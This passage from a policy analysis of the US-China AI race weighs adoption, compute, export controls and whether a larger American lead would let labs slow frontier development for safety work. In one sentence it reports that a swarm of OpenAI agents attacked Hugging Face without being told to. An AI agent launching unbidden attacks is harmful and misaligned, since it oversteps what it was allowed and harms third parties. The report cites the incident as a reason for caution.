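It is far from clear, though, that China is ahead on adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict each other, depending on who was asked and what counted as use. The Chinese government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027, but Goujon and colleagues consider this target vague and hard to measure. China leads in downloads of open models, but America is far ahead in revenue and users.

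China's advantages in energy and talent are also easy to overstate. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies AI development and regulation in China, notes that the country generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Extra power helps run inefficient chips but can't replace the advanced ones China lacks. Qian also cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

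Wide adoption also needs compute. If every Chinese factory and office used AI agents all day, they would need far more inference chips than the country has, not counting any work that small models could do on people's own devices. The compute gap therefore still matters, even if spending on frontier models is a poor measure of how much a country gains from AI, as these studies argue. Their broader claim that China may win on adoption depends on which measure of adoption turns out to matter, and existing measures conflict.

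### Whether a bigger lead would let America slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically powerful would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

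Amodei also argued that if America slowed down by more than its lead over China, Chinese developers would overtake it. He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". He said America should withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and block smuggling, remote access to data centres abroad and unauthorised distillation. He expected these measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

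The size of America's lead limits how much time its labs can gain for safety work by slowing down. Suppose America is nine months ahead, its labs halve their pace and Chinese labs keep theirs. China catches up after 18 months, by which time American labs have made nine months' worth of progress and gained nine months for safety work. If they slow by only a quarter, the lead lasts 36 months, but the total delay is still nine months.

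That falls short of the year or two that Amodei wants. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each doubling of the compute ratio adds about three months to the lead. In Rhodium's scenario, strict controls double the ratio in 2027, from 6 to 12, which would lengthen a nine-month lead to about a year. Ending distillation completely might add another four months. By this rough estimate, Amodei's measures could extend the lead to about 16 months if they worked perfectly, which is enough for his purpose but leaves little room for the measures to fall short.

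The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their pace. They learn much from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them too. If American labs halved their pace and Chinese labs fell to 80% of theirs, a nine-month lead would last 30 months and allow a 15-month delay. China might also choose to slow down. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the belief that China would not slow down one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries.

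However, Amodei's plan makes such cooperation harder. It ends with global coordination, including with China, but asks America to hold China back first. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory, according to *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik describes an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script.

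Qian replied in December that no lead would ever feel large enough. Several people in Washington told her that tighter controls would make America comfortable with slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large a lead would be enough. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win.

She blames this on other comparisons, including talent, data, electricity, commercial success, open models and adoption, because whenever America leads on one, people can worry about another. In many of their claims, people also confuse Chinese ambitions with achievements, or resources with useful capabilities. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

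Wanting a larger lead is partly reasonable, because the size of the current one is uncertain. Estimates of China's lag range from four to 14 months, depending on the models compared. If the lead is probably nine months but could be five, a cautious government can safely slow down by only five months. Better measurement could therefore provide some of the benefit of a larger lead without provoking China.

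Amodei's argument depends heavily on measuring the gap in months. A government can't work out how long it can wait from a dollar gap of more than $600 billion, or from a compute ratio that hasn't been converted into time. Even a lead measured in months could be misleading if AI soon improves itself with little human help. Rhodium Group identifies whether this will happen as the central question for American policy. A lead of a few months could settle the contest if self-improvement gives the leader a decisive advantage, but would matter much less if self-improvement works gradually.

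Amodei has not waited for a larger lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement while America maintains its export controls. President Trump fits Qian's description better. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he said that America was ahead of China and still opposed slowing down, because "whoever wins AI wins".
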